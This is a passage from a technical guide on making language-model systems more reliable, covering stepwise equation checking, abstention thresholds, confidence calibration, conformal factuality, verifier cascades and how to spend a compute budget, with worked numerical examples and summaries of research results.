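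This is a single-author pilot with 40 synthetic cases, each run five times, and the advantage of the middle arrangements over five workers did not meet the standard Santos had set in advance. It is weak evidence for any particular number of workers, but it fits the more general finding that very large and very small steps both have drawbacks.

### Checking claims while the model is reasoning

A system can check the steps of a task without splitting it into separate calls. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) checks equations as the model writes them. A program scans the text for completed equations and passes each one to algebra software, which compares the two sides numerically in about 25 milliseconds while the model keeps writing.

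If the two sides differ, the system deletes everything the model wrote after the faulty equation. It then adds a sentence that starts with "Wait", says that the line is incorrect and gives the two values. The model continues from there. The system intervenes at most three times per problem and never supplies the right answer.

They tested this on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each.

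| | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 7% |

The checks removed about 15% of the wrong answers for the best of these models and 2% for the weakest. Accuracy rose on answers in which the program found a faulty equation and stayed about the same on the rest, so the gain seems to come from the corrections. Tsui added "Wait" after errors that were already known, whereas here a program has to find them.

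Depending on the model, the program found a faulty equation in only 22% to 72% of wrong answers, and the models then reached the right answer in 21% to 51% of those cases. The program can't detect a mistake written in prose, a misread question, a bad strategy or a correct calculation from a false premise. It can also reject an equation that is true only under the problem's assumptions. Elimelech and colleagues compared their method only with unchecked answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on checking early rather than after the solution is finished.

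For factual work, the same approach suits anything a program can recalculate, such as totals, percentages, unit conversions and the number of years between two dates. In the factory example, a program could confirm that 20 injuries among 400 workers is 5 per 100, but not that there were 20 injuries. Checking the injury count requires a search, which is slower, so it may be better to search between steps than during them.

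### A test for whether to split

A developer can decide whether to split a task by running three versions of her system on the same pilot questions: one that does the whole task in one call, one that splits it into steps, and one that splits it and checks the work between steps. Suppose she gets these results on 200 questions.

| | Whole task | Split | Split with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 150 | 142 | 168 |

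Splitting the task made the system slightly worse, but adding checks more than made up for the loss. The checked version's gain over the version that did the whole task at once is unlikely to be chance. If the checked version alone was right on 30 questions and the whole-task version alone on 12, two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large about eight times in a thousand.

Comparing a split task with the whole task is fair only if both use similar amounts of compute. A split task with checks may use several times as many tokens, and the whole task might do just as well with a vote or a verifier at the end. When Santos gave a single agent the same token budget as a split system, the agent scored 6.5 points lower, but the difference could have been chance. Any advantage of splitting could therefore come from using more tokens.

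The pilot can also show where a split system loses accuracy. The developer runs each step once on inputs known to be correct and measures its accuracy. Suppose each of five steps is right 98% of the time. By the serial rule, the task should succeed about 90% of the time, but the split version above managed only 71%. Most of the loss must then come from the plan, from information lost or distorted between steps, or from how the system combines the results. More votes on each step would recover little of it, so she should change the plan or the records that the steps pass on. If the whole system instead does about as well as the serial rule predicts, the errors come mainly from the steps themselves, and she can add votes or checks to the least accurate ones.

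## Deciding when to withhold an answer

Even after voting and verification, some of a system's answers are probably right but far from certain. The developer has to decide which of these answers to show users. That decision depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how well the system can estimate the chance that an answer is right.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a withheld answer scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability q of being right, showing it earns on average

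q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only if the system's confidence q exceeds t, so the system should show an answer only then. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with 70% confidence then has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the system should withhold it even though it is probably right.

If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right answer does good, the developer can set t, the confidence a model needs before it answers, to L/(1 + L). For example, a wrong answer that does four times as much harm gives a threshold of 80%. Ordinary benchmarks set L to zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

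The benchmark scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose is based on this rule. They give the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3. Some national exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalised wrong answers. If each question states the threshold, one model could be the best at every value of t. Otherwise, a cautious model will score higher under some penalties, and one that answers more readily will score higher under others.

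### The curve of error against answer rate

Suppose a well-calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, 200 each at 95%, 85%, 70%, 50% and 20% confidence. The table shows what happens as the system lowers its confidence threshold and answers more questions.

| Lowest confidence shown | 95% | 85% | 70% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Right answers | 190 | 360 | 500 | 600 | 640 |
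| Wrong answers | 10 | 40 | 100 | 200 | 360 |
| Error rate among answers | 5% | 10% | 16.7% | 25% | 36% |
| Total score at t = 0.75 | 160 | 240 | 200 | 0 | −440 |

Plotting the error rate against the answer rate gives a risk–coverage curve, where "coverage" means the answer rate, not the chance that at least one sample is correct. The curve ends at 36%, the error rate when the system withholds nothing. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at 36%, because withholding would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion. If confidence separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the error rate would stay at zero up to an answer rate of 64%. A lower curve is better, but two curves can cross, so the developer should compare them at the answer rate she needs.

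The score is highest at an answer rate of 40%, which is the rate the rule produces. At an answer rate of 80%, 75% of answers are right but the score is zero, because the net penalty from answers with 70% and 50% confidence cancels the gain from the more confident ones. The threshold t is therefore the minimum confidence for each answer, not a target for average accuracy. A developer who only needs 75% of answers to be right overall can let the model answer twice as many questions.

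### When confidence is badly calibrated

Suppose the same model reports its confidence in the five groups as 99%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60%. The answers keep their order, so the curve doesn't change. But a system that applies t = 0.75 to the reported figures will show the first four groups and score 0 instead of 240. The developer can easily fix this by moving the cut-off to just above 90%, because the pilot will show that answers with a reported confidence of 90% are right only 70% of the time.

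Changing the cut-off cannot help if the confidence signal fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for their confidence as a percentage, gave a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. If a model reports 99% confidence for every answer and 64% of its answers are right, the only accurate correction is to assign every answer 64% confidence. The system would then withhold every answer at a threshold of t = 0.75.

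### Where to get the confidence

A developer can estimate how likely an answer is to be correct by asking the model to state its confidence as a number, reading its token probabilities, counting how many samples agree (or computing their semantic entropy), taking a verifier's score, or training a probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these signals are not interchangeable, since a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, and vice versa.

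Recent comparisons have found no clearly best signal. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three signals for gpt-4.1-mini on 50 questions from the science test GPQA. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31), followed by stated confidence (0.21) and the probability the model gave to "True" when judging its own answer (0.19). But error averaged across answer rates was lower with stated confidence (0.30) than with agreement (0.44). With so few questions, chance could explain any of these differences. On competition mathematics all three signals were weak, and the paper concludes that none is reliable enough to use alone.

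If the system has a source document, a small verifier may be the best choice. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, compared language models prompted to score claims with much smaller models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim. The small models did as well or better on biographies. They report that the small models used less than a hundredth of the compute, though their own estimates for calls of equal length suggest about a thirtieth in the comparison that used the least compute. Larger language models didn't reliably give better scores than smaller ones. Asking the language models for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, and averaging several responses helped.

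Probes can detect information that a model's stated confidence leaves out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites work in which probes had an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. Probes need access to the model's internals, so they can't be used on most commercial models.

Training can improve several signals at once. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained models to state better-calibrated confidence, which also raised the AUROC of a score based on token probabilities from 0.84 to 0.88. When the researchers averaged stated confidence over the samples that agreed, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 17.6 to 9.7 points. The gap was larger on unfamiliar kinds of question, where it fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points.

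### Letting the model decide

For an ordinary model, the surrounding program should apply the threshold for abstaining. Stating the penalty in the prompt and letting the model decide would be simpler, but *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested penalties from 0 to 100 and found that models did not abstain more as the penalty rose. The models would have scored much better if a program had applied the threshold rule to their stated confidence.

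Models also withhold many answers that they would have got right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) first made models answer every question and then let them abstain. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o abstained on 65% of the questions it had got right and 85% of those it had got wrong. In every 1,000 questions, abstaining would remove 307 wrong answers and 415 right ones. The error rate among the remaining answers would fall from 36% to 20%, but only 28% of questions would get an answer. Gemma 4 31B abstained much less often, on 14% of the questions it had got right and 17% of those it had got wrong, so its abstentions removed few errors.

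Some of the correct answers GPT-4o lost were probably lucky guesses. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports the same accuracy for GPT-4o on questions with four options. If all the wrong answers were blind guesses, about 120 of the right ones would also have been guesses, which is less than a third of the loss. The study also found that GPT-4o's confidence predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or other features. The model seems to act on its confidence, but nobody chose its threshold for the task.

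### Conformal factuality

For a long answer, a system can withhold only the doubtful claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, describe how to do this so that everything left in the answer is true with a chosen probability, such as 90%:

1. Collect n questions, have the model answer them, split the answers into claims, and label each claim true or false by hand.
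2. Give each claim a confidence score. Their most promising method draws five more answers and counts how many contain the claim.
3. For each question, write down the score of the highest-scoring false claim. Answers without false claims get the lowest possible value.
4. Sort these n scores from low to high. The cut-off is the score in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.
5. For each new question, delete every claim that scores at or below the cut-off and merge the rest into a paragraph.

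With 99 labelled questions, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score. The highest-scoring false claim from a new answer adds a 100th score. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, this score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the cut-off removes that claim and every other false claim in the answer. This guarantee holds however poor the confidence scores are, but poorer scores make the system delete more true claims.

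Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. The share of biographies without a false claim rose from about 25% to 80%, and the method kept about half of the claims. In a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, for example, it removed his date of birth and his award nominations but kept the outline of his career. On questions people had typed into Google, the share of fully correct answers rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method removed a quarter of the claims. In mathematics, it achieved a similar gain by removing only a tenth.

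The guarantee holds only on average over questions, so a rate of 90% could mean 98% on easy questions and 82% on hard ones. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found that filtered answers were much less likely to be correct when their subjects were probably rare in the training text. According to *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), no method can give an exact guarantee for each question without strong assumptions.

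New answers must also resemble the labelled ones. When Chen and colleagues set the cut-off using GPT-4's claims and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, accuracy could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Accuracy also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough such false claims to the labelled set brought accuracy back to the target but left many more answers empty. A developer who changes the model should therefore label a new set of answers.

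### How much text is lost

When the target is high, the method can delete most of what the model wrote. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied it to a system in which the model decides what to search for. The table shows results for GPT-6 Luna at a 95% target.

| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with any text left | 36% | 17% | 51% |
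| Claims kept | 24% | 11% | 43% |
| Non-empty answers with every claim supported | 95% | 89% | 96% |

On Natural Questions, the method gave no answer to five in six questions. Of the answers it did give, 89% were fully supported, up from 65% without filtering but below the target. The guarantee can still hold because empty answers count as correct, which raises the rate to 98%.

These tests used only 60 questions per dataset, and GPT-6 Luna judged its own claims. Each cut-off came from 30 questions. With so few, a 95% target sets the cut-off at the highest score of any false claim in the set, so one false claim with a high score can leave most answers with no claims.

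Cherian and colleagues offer two ways to keep more of an answer. They trained a combination of four confidence scores, which raised the share of claims kept at a 90% target from 24% to 39% on medical questions. They also let the target vary by question, choosing a probability at which at least 70% of the claims should be kept and reporting it to the user. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept almost all of it. The reported probabilities, mostly between 50% and 85%, matched the measured accuracy well. Giving a fuller answer with a lower probability seems more useful than giving an empty one, provided the user notices the number.

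### Training a model to abstain

The most direct training method teaches a model to decline the questions it previously got wrong. Altinisik and colleagues compared this refusal training with their own method, which trains a model to check its answers. Refusal training cut Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 6.9%, but it also cut right answers from 77.0% to 64.3%. Right answers fell more in the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, from 55.5% to 33.5%.

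The threshold rule shows when such a loss is worth accepting. The table gives Gemma-2-9B's score per 100 questions, calculated from its shares of right and wrong answers.

| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.0 | 11.0 | −121.0 |
| Refusal training | 57.4 | 43.6 | 2.2 |
| Trained to check itself | 64.6 | 45.2 | −13.0 |

Self-checking does better at the two lower thresholds, but refusal training does better when the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. A developer whose users need different levels of caution would have to train and run several models.

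*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) trains one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. The paper attributes the failure of an earlier attempt to a common reinforcement-learning method that divides each group of rewards by its standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly in half of its attempts and abstains in the other half. After the division, wrong answers get −1 and abstentions get +1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty therefore has little effect on what the model learns.

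Removing the division and gradually scaling down the rewards at high thresholds kept those rewards from dominating training. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, a model with 4 billion parameters went from withholding about 19% of its answers to withholding 49%. Accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target. When told to answer everything, the model did about as well as one trained in the ordinary way, so learning to withhold answers had done little to reduce its ability.

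The method worked much less well on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, where the model knew only about 5% of the answers, its accuracy fell short of the stated targets by an average of 38 points, almost the same as after ordinary training. The paper attributes this to missing knowledge, which leaves little room to separate solvable questions from unsolvable ones. But a model that knows so few answers should decline nearly all the questions when the target is high, and this model did not.

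### What to offer instead of silence

Users may prefer an uncertain answer to none, and someone who gets no answer may turn to a less careful source. The threshold rule can account for this by deducting s points for the lost usefulness of a withheld answer, instead of scoring it zero. The threshold then falls from t to t − s(1 − t). With t = 0.75 and s = 0.2, the new threshold is 0.70. This allows slightly less certain answers, but it doesn't justify showing an answer that is probably wrong when errors would do serious harm.

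A model can often give a partial answer instead of choosing between a full answer and none. If it has high confidence that Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky but low confidence about the town, it can give only the state. Conformal factuality similarly deletes the claims with the lowest confidence, although the remaining text may no longer answer the question.

The system can also show the answer and mark it as uncertain. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to flag individual uncertain claims, so the reader knows which ones to check. But words such as "unlikely" are a risky way to express doubt. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models rank such words much as people do but assign them inflated probabilities, and that using larger models did not reliably fix this. It is safer to give a figure from the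 pilot, such as "about seven in ten answers like this are right".

Finally, the system can pass the question to a stronger model or a person. If doing so is worth v points on average after its cost, the system should answer by itself only when its confidence exceeds t + v(1 − t). With t = 0.75 and v = 0.4, the threshold rises from 75% to 85%, so the system should withhold more answers when it has a good fallback. The developer should measure v on the questions the system would pass on, because these are harder than average and the stronger model may share many of the first model's errors.

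## Spending a fixed compute budget

A system can spend extra compute on a doubtful question by passing it to a stronger model, letting the same model reason for longer, drawing another sample, running a search or calling a verifier. These options remove different errors, so the best choice depends on which errors remain.

| Extra compute on | Errors it can remove | Errors it tends to leave |
|---|---|---|
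| A stronger model | Gaps in the first model's knowledge or skill | Errors that both models make |
| Longer reasoning | Slips in calculation, unfinished answers | Missing facts |
| Another sample | Errors that vary between samples | Errors that recur |
| A search | Missing or outdated facts | Errors in the sources |
| A verifier call | Wrong answers the verifier recognises | Errors in its blind spots |

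### The largest gain per unit of cost

To compare these options, the developer needs a single measure of gain. Using the same L as in the threshold rule (the harm of a wrong answer relative to the good of a right one), the net score is

share of answers that are right − L × share that are wrong

She estimates how much each option would raise this score, divides by the compute it uses, and chooses the option with the highest ratio. Suppose a verifier call would add 4 points for 1 unit of compute, and a stronger model would add 15 points for 8 units. The verifier call gives 4 points per unit and the stronger model about 1.9, so she chooses the verifier call first. She then has to estimate the gains again, because the verifier may catch some of the errors that the stronger model would have avoided.

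The rule can miss options that help only in combination. A second vote never helps on average, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie, but two extra votes can help. It therefore makes sense to compare bundles, such as two more votes or a new sample with a check.

### Six calls per question

Suppose the budget allows six calls per question, and a verifier call costs as much as a sample. The model has a base accuracy of 0.7, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Each question has two possible answers. Three plans fit the budget:

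- Vote: draw five samples and return the majority answer.
- Checked retries: draw a sample and check it, up to three times, and return the first accepted answer.
- Checked vote: take a vote of five, check the winner, and withhold it if the verifier rejects it.

The table gives percentages for two sets of questions with the same base accuracy. In the first, every question is equally hard. In the second, the model is always wrong on 20% of questions and right 87.5% of the time on the rest.

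| | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Average calls | Net score, L = 1 | Net score, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard: vote | 83.7 | 16.3 | 0 | 5 | 67.4 | 18.5 |
| Equally hard: checked retries | 85.6 | 12.2 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 73.4 | 36.7 |
| Equally hard: checked vote | 75.3 | 4.9 | 19.8 | 6 | 70.4 | 55.8 |
| 20% always wrong: vote | 78.7 | 21.3 | 0 | 5 | 57.4 | −6.4 |
| 20% always wrong: checked retries | 76.0 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 59.2 | 8.9 |
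| 20% always wrong: checked vote | 70.8 | 6.4 | 22.8 | 6 | 64.5 | 45.3 |

If every question is equally hard, checked retries score higher than the vote whatever the penalty for an error, L. If the model is always wrong on some questions, the vote gives more right answers, and checked retries score higher only when L is above about 0.6. The checked vote loses many right answers but removes most of the wrong ones. It scores highest of the three when L is above 1.4 if the questions are equally hard, and above 0.5 if the model always gets some wrong. A developer who knows her error rates but not L therefore can't tell which plan is best.

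These figures assume that the verifier judges each attempt independently, so it can accept an error that it rejected in an earlier attempt. If the model instead repeated one wrong answer on the hopeless questions and the verifier always gave it the same verdict, checked retries would return wrong answers to 9.6% of questions rather than 16.8%.

A rejection also makes it more likely that the question is one the model always gets wrong. That chance is 20% before any check, 50% after one rejection and 80% after two. A third attempt would then return a right answer about 16% of the time and a wrong one about 25%. The system would do better to stop after two rejections and either withhold the answer or use the remaining calls for a search.

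### A controller that chooses at each step

A controller automates this kind of decision. The one in Aksu's *Maestro Order* works on the log-odds that the current answer is right:

1. Draw one answer and estimate its log-odds.
2. For each available action, such as more votes, another verifier, a revision or splitting the task, estimate the rise in log-odds and divide it by the cost.
3. If the highest ratio is below a set minimum, stop. Otherwise take that action and update the log-odds.
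4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the ratio is too low or the budget runs out.
5. Return the answer if its log-odds exceed a threshold, and withhold it otherwise.

In Aksu's simulated chain of verifiers, where Λ is 6, each acceptance adds log 6, or 1.79, to the log-odds. Each verifier takes more calls than the one before, so the gain per extra call falls from 0.64 for the first verifier to 0.50 for the second, 0.42 for the third and 0.32 for the fourth. At the start, two extra votes would add only 0.05 per call, so the controller begins with a verifier. If the minimum gain per call were set at 0.45, the controller would stop after the second verifier.

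These choices depend on accurate estimates of Λ. The eight judge models that Iyengar analysed had an average Λ of 1.8 on MATH-500, so one acceptance from such a judge adds about 0.6, a third of what the simulation assumes. The controller updates its estimates whenever it receives the true answer, for example from a tool, a set of held-out questions or a human spot-check. But it could still overestimate how much a second verifier adds if it measures each verifier separately, because errors that passed the first are more likely to pass the second.

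Log-odds are also a doubtful measure of value when many questions share one budget. Raising an answer's probability from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to its log-odds, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. If both improvements took the same compute, the controller would choose the second, even though it prevents only 9 errors per thousand questions and the first prevents 400. The net score avoids this problem.

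Every question in the simulation was equally hard, so the simulation can't show how much compute the controller would save on easy questions, which Aksu expects to be the controller's main practical benefit. The simulation also gives little support to Aksu's preference for combining votes with verifiers. Two verifiers alone reached 97.8% accuracy with 7.4 calls, and putting a vote of five before them raised accuracy only to 98.0%, with 16 calls.

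### Ending a vote early

A system can often end a vote before it has drawn every sample. In a vote of five, the result can't change once three samples agree. At p = 0.7, stopping there takes 3.9 samples on average instead of 5 and always gives the same answer as the full vote.

Adaptive-Consistency (Aggarwal et al., 2023) saves more by accepting a small risk. After each sample, it estimates the probability that the leading answer would also win an unlimited vote, and it stops when this exceeds a set level, such as 95%. Suppose there are two possible answers and, before the vote, the probability that a sample gives the first answer is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. If the leader has *a* votes and the other answer has *b*, the probability that the leader is the more common answer equals the chance that *a* + *b* + 1 fair coin tosses give at most *a* heads. This is 93.8% at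 three votes to none and 96.9% at four to none, so a unanimous vote stops after four samples. If one sample disagrees, the leader needs six votes.

The 95% is an average over easy and close questions, so the risk is higher on the close ones. If a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45% of the time, there is a 4.1% chance that the first four votes all go to the less common answer, and a further 1.8% chance that voting stops with that answer ahead six to one. Voting can also stop on that answer at later counts, which adds to the risk.

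Successors from 2025 and 2026 offer guarantees on the error instead. One classical way to get such a guarantee is a sequential test. With two possible answers, this amounts to stopping when one leads by k votes, which is the rule used in MAKER, the system that solved the million-step puzzle. If the model gives its preferred answer at least 60% of the time, stopping at a lead of eight returns the other answer less than 4% of the time. This takes about 37 samples on average at 60%, but only about 9 at 95%.

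All these rules protect against stopping before the model's most common answer has emerged, but they don't check whether that answer is true. Voting is least able to correct a mistake that the model repeats every time, yet the system spends the least compute on such mistakes because the vote stops as early as it can when all the answers agree.

### Cascades and checks for uncertain answers

A cascade sends every question to a small model and passes only the low-confidence ones to a large model. Suppose the small model uses 1 unit of compute per question, the large one uses 8, and the small model answers 600 of 1,000 questions with high confidence. The cascade then uses 4,200 units: 1,000 for the small model and 3,200 for the large model to answer the remaining 400 questions. Sending all 1,000 questions directly to the large model would use 8,000.

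| Right answers | Confident on 600 | Doubtful on 400 | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 570 | 160 | 1 |
| Expensive model only | 576 | 280 | 8 |
| Cascade | 570 | 280 | 4.2 |

The cascade gets 850 questions right, compared with 856 for the larger model alone, and uses about half the compute. The saving depends on measuring confidence with little compute. If the system measured confidence by drawing five samples from the smaller model, the cascade would use 8.2 units of compute per question, more than sending every question to the larger model.

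*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to detecting factual errors. The system draws ten samples from a model and measures how far they agree in meaning. It accepts the model's answer if agreement is high and flags it as an error if agreement is low. It draws ten samples from a second model and compares the two sets only if agreement is in the middle range.

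The first experiment tested how much information the agreement among one model's samples contains. A neural network trained to predict errors from the full pattern of agreement did little better than the best existing measures. Adding a second model raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10, and even a weaker second model could help.

On three sets of factual questions, the system kept 95% of this gain while calling the second model on 72% to 87% of questions, which reduced calls to that model by 13.5% to 28%. Keeping 80% of the gain required checking 52% to 63% of questions. Xue and colleagues describe the added compute as very low, but these figures don't support that when the second model is large. Checking every answer of a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one adds ten times the original compute, and checking 72% of them still adds about seven times. The models also date from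 2024 or earlier.

The middle range excludes mistakes that a model makes consistently. If a model gives the same false answer ten times, this system accepts it without running the second model, which might well have answered differently. A developer can reduce this risk by also checking a random share of the unanimous answers.

Verifiers can form a cascade too. *Solve-Detect-Verify* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to check mathematical solutions in a fast mode, with little written reasoning, and a slow mode. The system runs several fast checks on a whole solution and accepts their verdict if enough of them agree. Otherwise it runs slow checks, one for every eight fast ones. Without special training, fast checks used 27 to 40 times fewer tokens than slow ones, but only 39% to 56% of the errors they reported were real. At that ratio, eight fast checks use about a quarter as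 many tokens as one slow check. If 30% of solutions then needed a slow check, the system would use, on average, a little over half as many tokens as running one slow check on every solution.

The system also saves compute while the model is solving the problem. When the model writes a word of hesitation such as "hmm", the program pauses and prompts it to judge whether the solution is already complete. If so, the verifier checks the solution at once. If the verifier finds an error, the model writes one new solution using the feedback, and the system returns that solution without checking it. On a set of competition problems, Zhong and colleagues report higher accuracy than ordinary voting with about a quarter as many solutions. They tested only mathematics, where a checker can find errors by reworking the steps.

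### Longer reasoning or a second check

A developer can let the model reason for longer instead of adding a check. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared the two with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. In the added check, a second call has the model test its own answer in at least two ways. A controller predicts whether this call would correct an error and skips it if a correction seems unlikely. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets.

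| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0% (4,313) | 93.4% (1,180) | 76.5% (2,234) |
| Check every answer | 75.5% (8,125) | 93.4% (2,932) | 72.3% (4,794) |
| Check selected answers | 76.3% (7,104) | 94.5% (1,335) | not reported |
| One attempt, limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0% (5,124) | 94.5% (1,157) | not reported |
| Vote of five | not reported | not reported | 78.4% (11,343) |

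On MATH-500, raising the first attempt's token limit added 21 points of accuracy per thousand extra tokens, while selective checking added about 6. On GSM8K, the higher limit lowered average token use because fewer unfinished attempts needed a separate call to extract an answer. Dip and colleagues therefore recommend setting this limit before adding any check.

That advice seems sound, but much of the gain came from letting the model finish. The lower limit had cut off 45% of the attempts on MATH-500. On GSM8K, it cut off only 38 of 1,319 attempts, and checking raised accuracy on those from 16% to 53%. On the attempts the model had finished, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether more reasoning would improve an answer that is already complete.

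Selective checking also changes fewer right answers into wrong ones. On MATH-500, this happened on 1.0% of questions, compared with 2.2% when every answer was checked. A simple formula chose which answers to check almost as well as a trained language model, with an accuracy of 75.9% compared with 76.3%. The formula was based mainly on whether the answering model had finished, how many tokens it had used and estimates of the question's difficulty.

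On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, checking every answer lowered accuracy by four points and used more than twice as many tokens as a single attempt. Voting over five answers raised accuracy by two points and used about five times as many tokens as a single attempt.

Longer reasoning is also less dependable for facts than for mathematics. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found that it does not reliably help on knowledge questions. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact it never learned, though reasoning may still help it recall a half-remembered fact, rule out some answers or abstain when it should.

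The newer HalluHard results on legal questions suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on the model, since reasoning helped GPT-5.2 but more effort made little difference to Claude Opus 4.5. Developers should therefore plot the error rate and the answer rate against reasoning length on their own factual questions. If the curves are flat, a search is probably a better use of the same compute.

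### Choosing among verifiers as questions arrive

The best verifier may change as users start asking different questions. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, describe OMVV, a controller that chooses among several cheap verifiers and an expensive, more reliable check. For each answer, it takes five steps:

1. Pick a cheap verifier at random, favouring those with a good record of accuracy and cost.
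2. Combine its score with the share of the model's other samples that agree with the answer.
3. Accept the answer if the combined score is above an upper threshold and reject it if the score is below a lower one. In between, pay for the reliable check.
4. Send a small random share of the accepted and rejected answers to the reliable check as well.
5. Use the results to adjust the thresholds and the verifier's record.

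The random audits in step 4 matter because they provide the only evidence that a verifier is accepting too many wrong answers. Each verifier has its own thresholds. Suppose the developer wants the system to accept at most 20% of wrong answers. Whenever the reliable check finds a wrong answer, the upper threshold rises by 0.8 of a step if the verifier had accepted it and falls by 0.2 of a step if it hadn't. These changes balance when the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers.

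The size of each step also depends on how likely the answer was to be audited. An answer with a 5% chance of an audit stands for about 20 similar answers, so its step is 20 times as large. The lower threshold works the same way for right answers that the system rejects.

Hajihashemi and Shen prove that, with high probability, both error rates stay within a margin of their targets, and that this margin shrinks as the system handles more answers. The guarantee holds even if the questions change over time. They also prove that, on a measure combining accuracy and cost, the system's average shortfall compared with the best single verifier tends to zero.

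They tested OMVV on answers from GPT-4o-mini, with two small verifiers and a target of 20% for both error rates. The table shows the results for TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. A cost of 1 means running the reliable check on every answer.

| | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B only | 80.25% | 40.3% | 4.1% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B only | 80.50% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 0.34 |
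| OMVV | 83.25% | 19.9% | 19.9% | 0.28 |

By these figures, OMVV has a Λ of about 4, compared with about 2.5 for each verifier used alone. It also had the highest accuracy and used the least compute on three tests of mathematics and logic. Switching between verifiers may not explain the gain, because OMVV also uses agreement among samples and adapts each verifier's scores. Hajihashemi and Shen attribute the improvement to all three features together.

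For TriviaQA, the reliable check was GPT-4o acting as a judge. The guarantee therefore limits disagreement with GPT-4o and does not cover errors that GPT-4o also misses. A developer could use a database lookup or a human reviewer instead, but would have to run fewer checks or spend more on them.

### Planning from a pilot

Iyengar's SPLIT chooses a plan before the system sees any new questions. It works from a pilot:

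1. Draw samples from each available model, usually 32 per question, and record which are right and what the verifier says about them.
2. Estimate how difficulty varies. If a model gets 0, 10 or 30 of its 32 samples right on different questions, p clearly differs between them, and SPLIT fits a distribution to these counts.
3. Estimate how strongly the models tend to fail on the same questions.
4. Estimate the verifier's true-accept and false-accept rates, how they vary with the question, and how often repeated calls make the same mistake.
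5. Predict the share of right answers for every plan that fits the budget, and choose the highest.

If generating a sample takes c units of compute and a verifier call takes v, a budget of B units allows B/(c + kv) samples, rounded down, with k verifier calls each. For example, when c and v are both 1, a budget of 6 allows three samples with one call each or one sample with five calls.

For a single model, the prediction uses the formula for retrying after a rejection, averaged over the fitted questions. For two models, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of samples. Let a₁ be the probability that a sample from model 1 is correct and passes the verifier, and s₁ and s₂ the probabilities that a sample from each model passes at all. Model 1 then supplies a correct returned answer with probability

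∫₀¹ n₁a₁ (1 − s₁u)^(n₁ − 1) × (1 − s₂u)^(n₂) du

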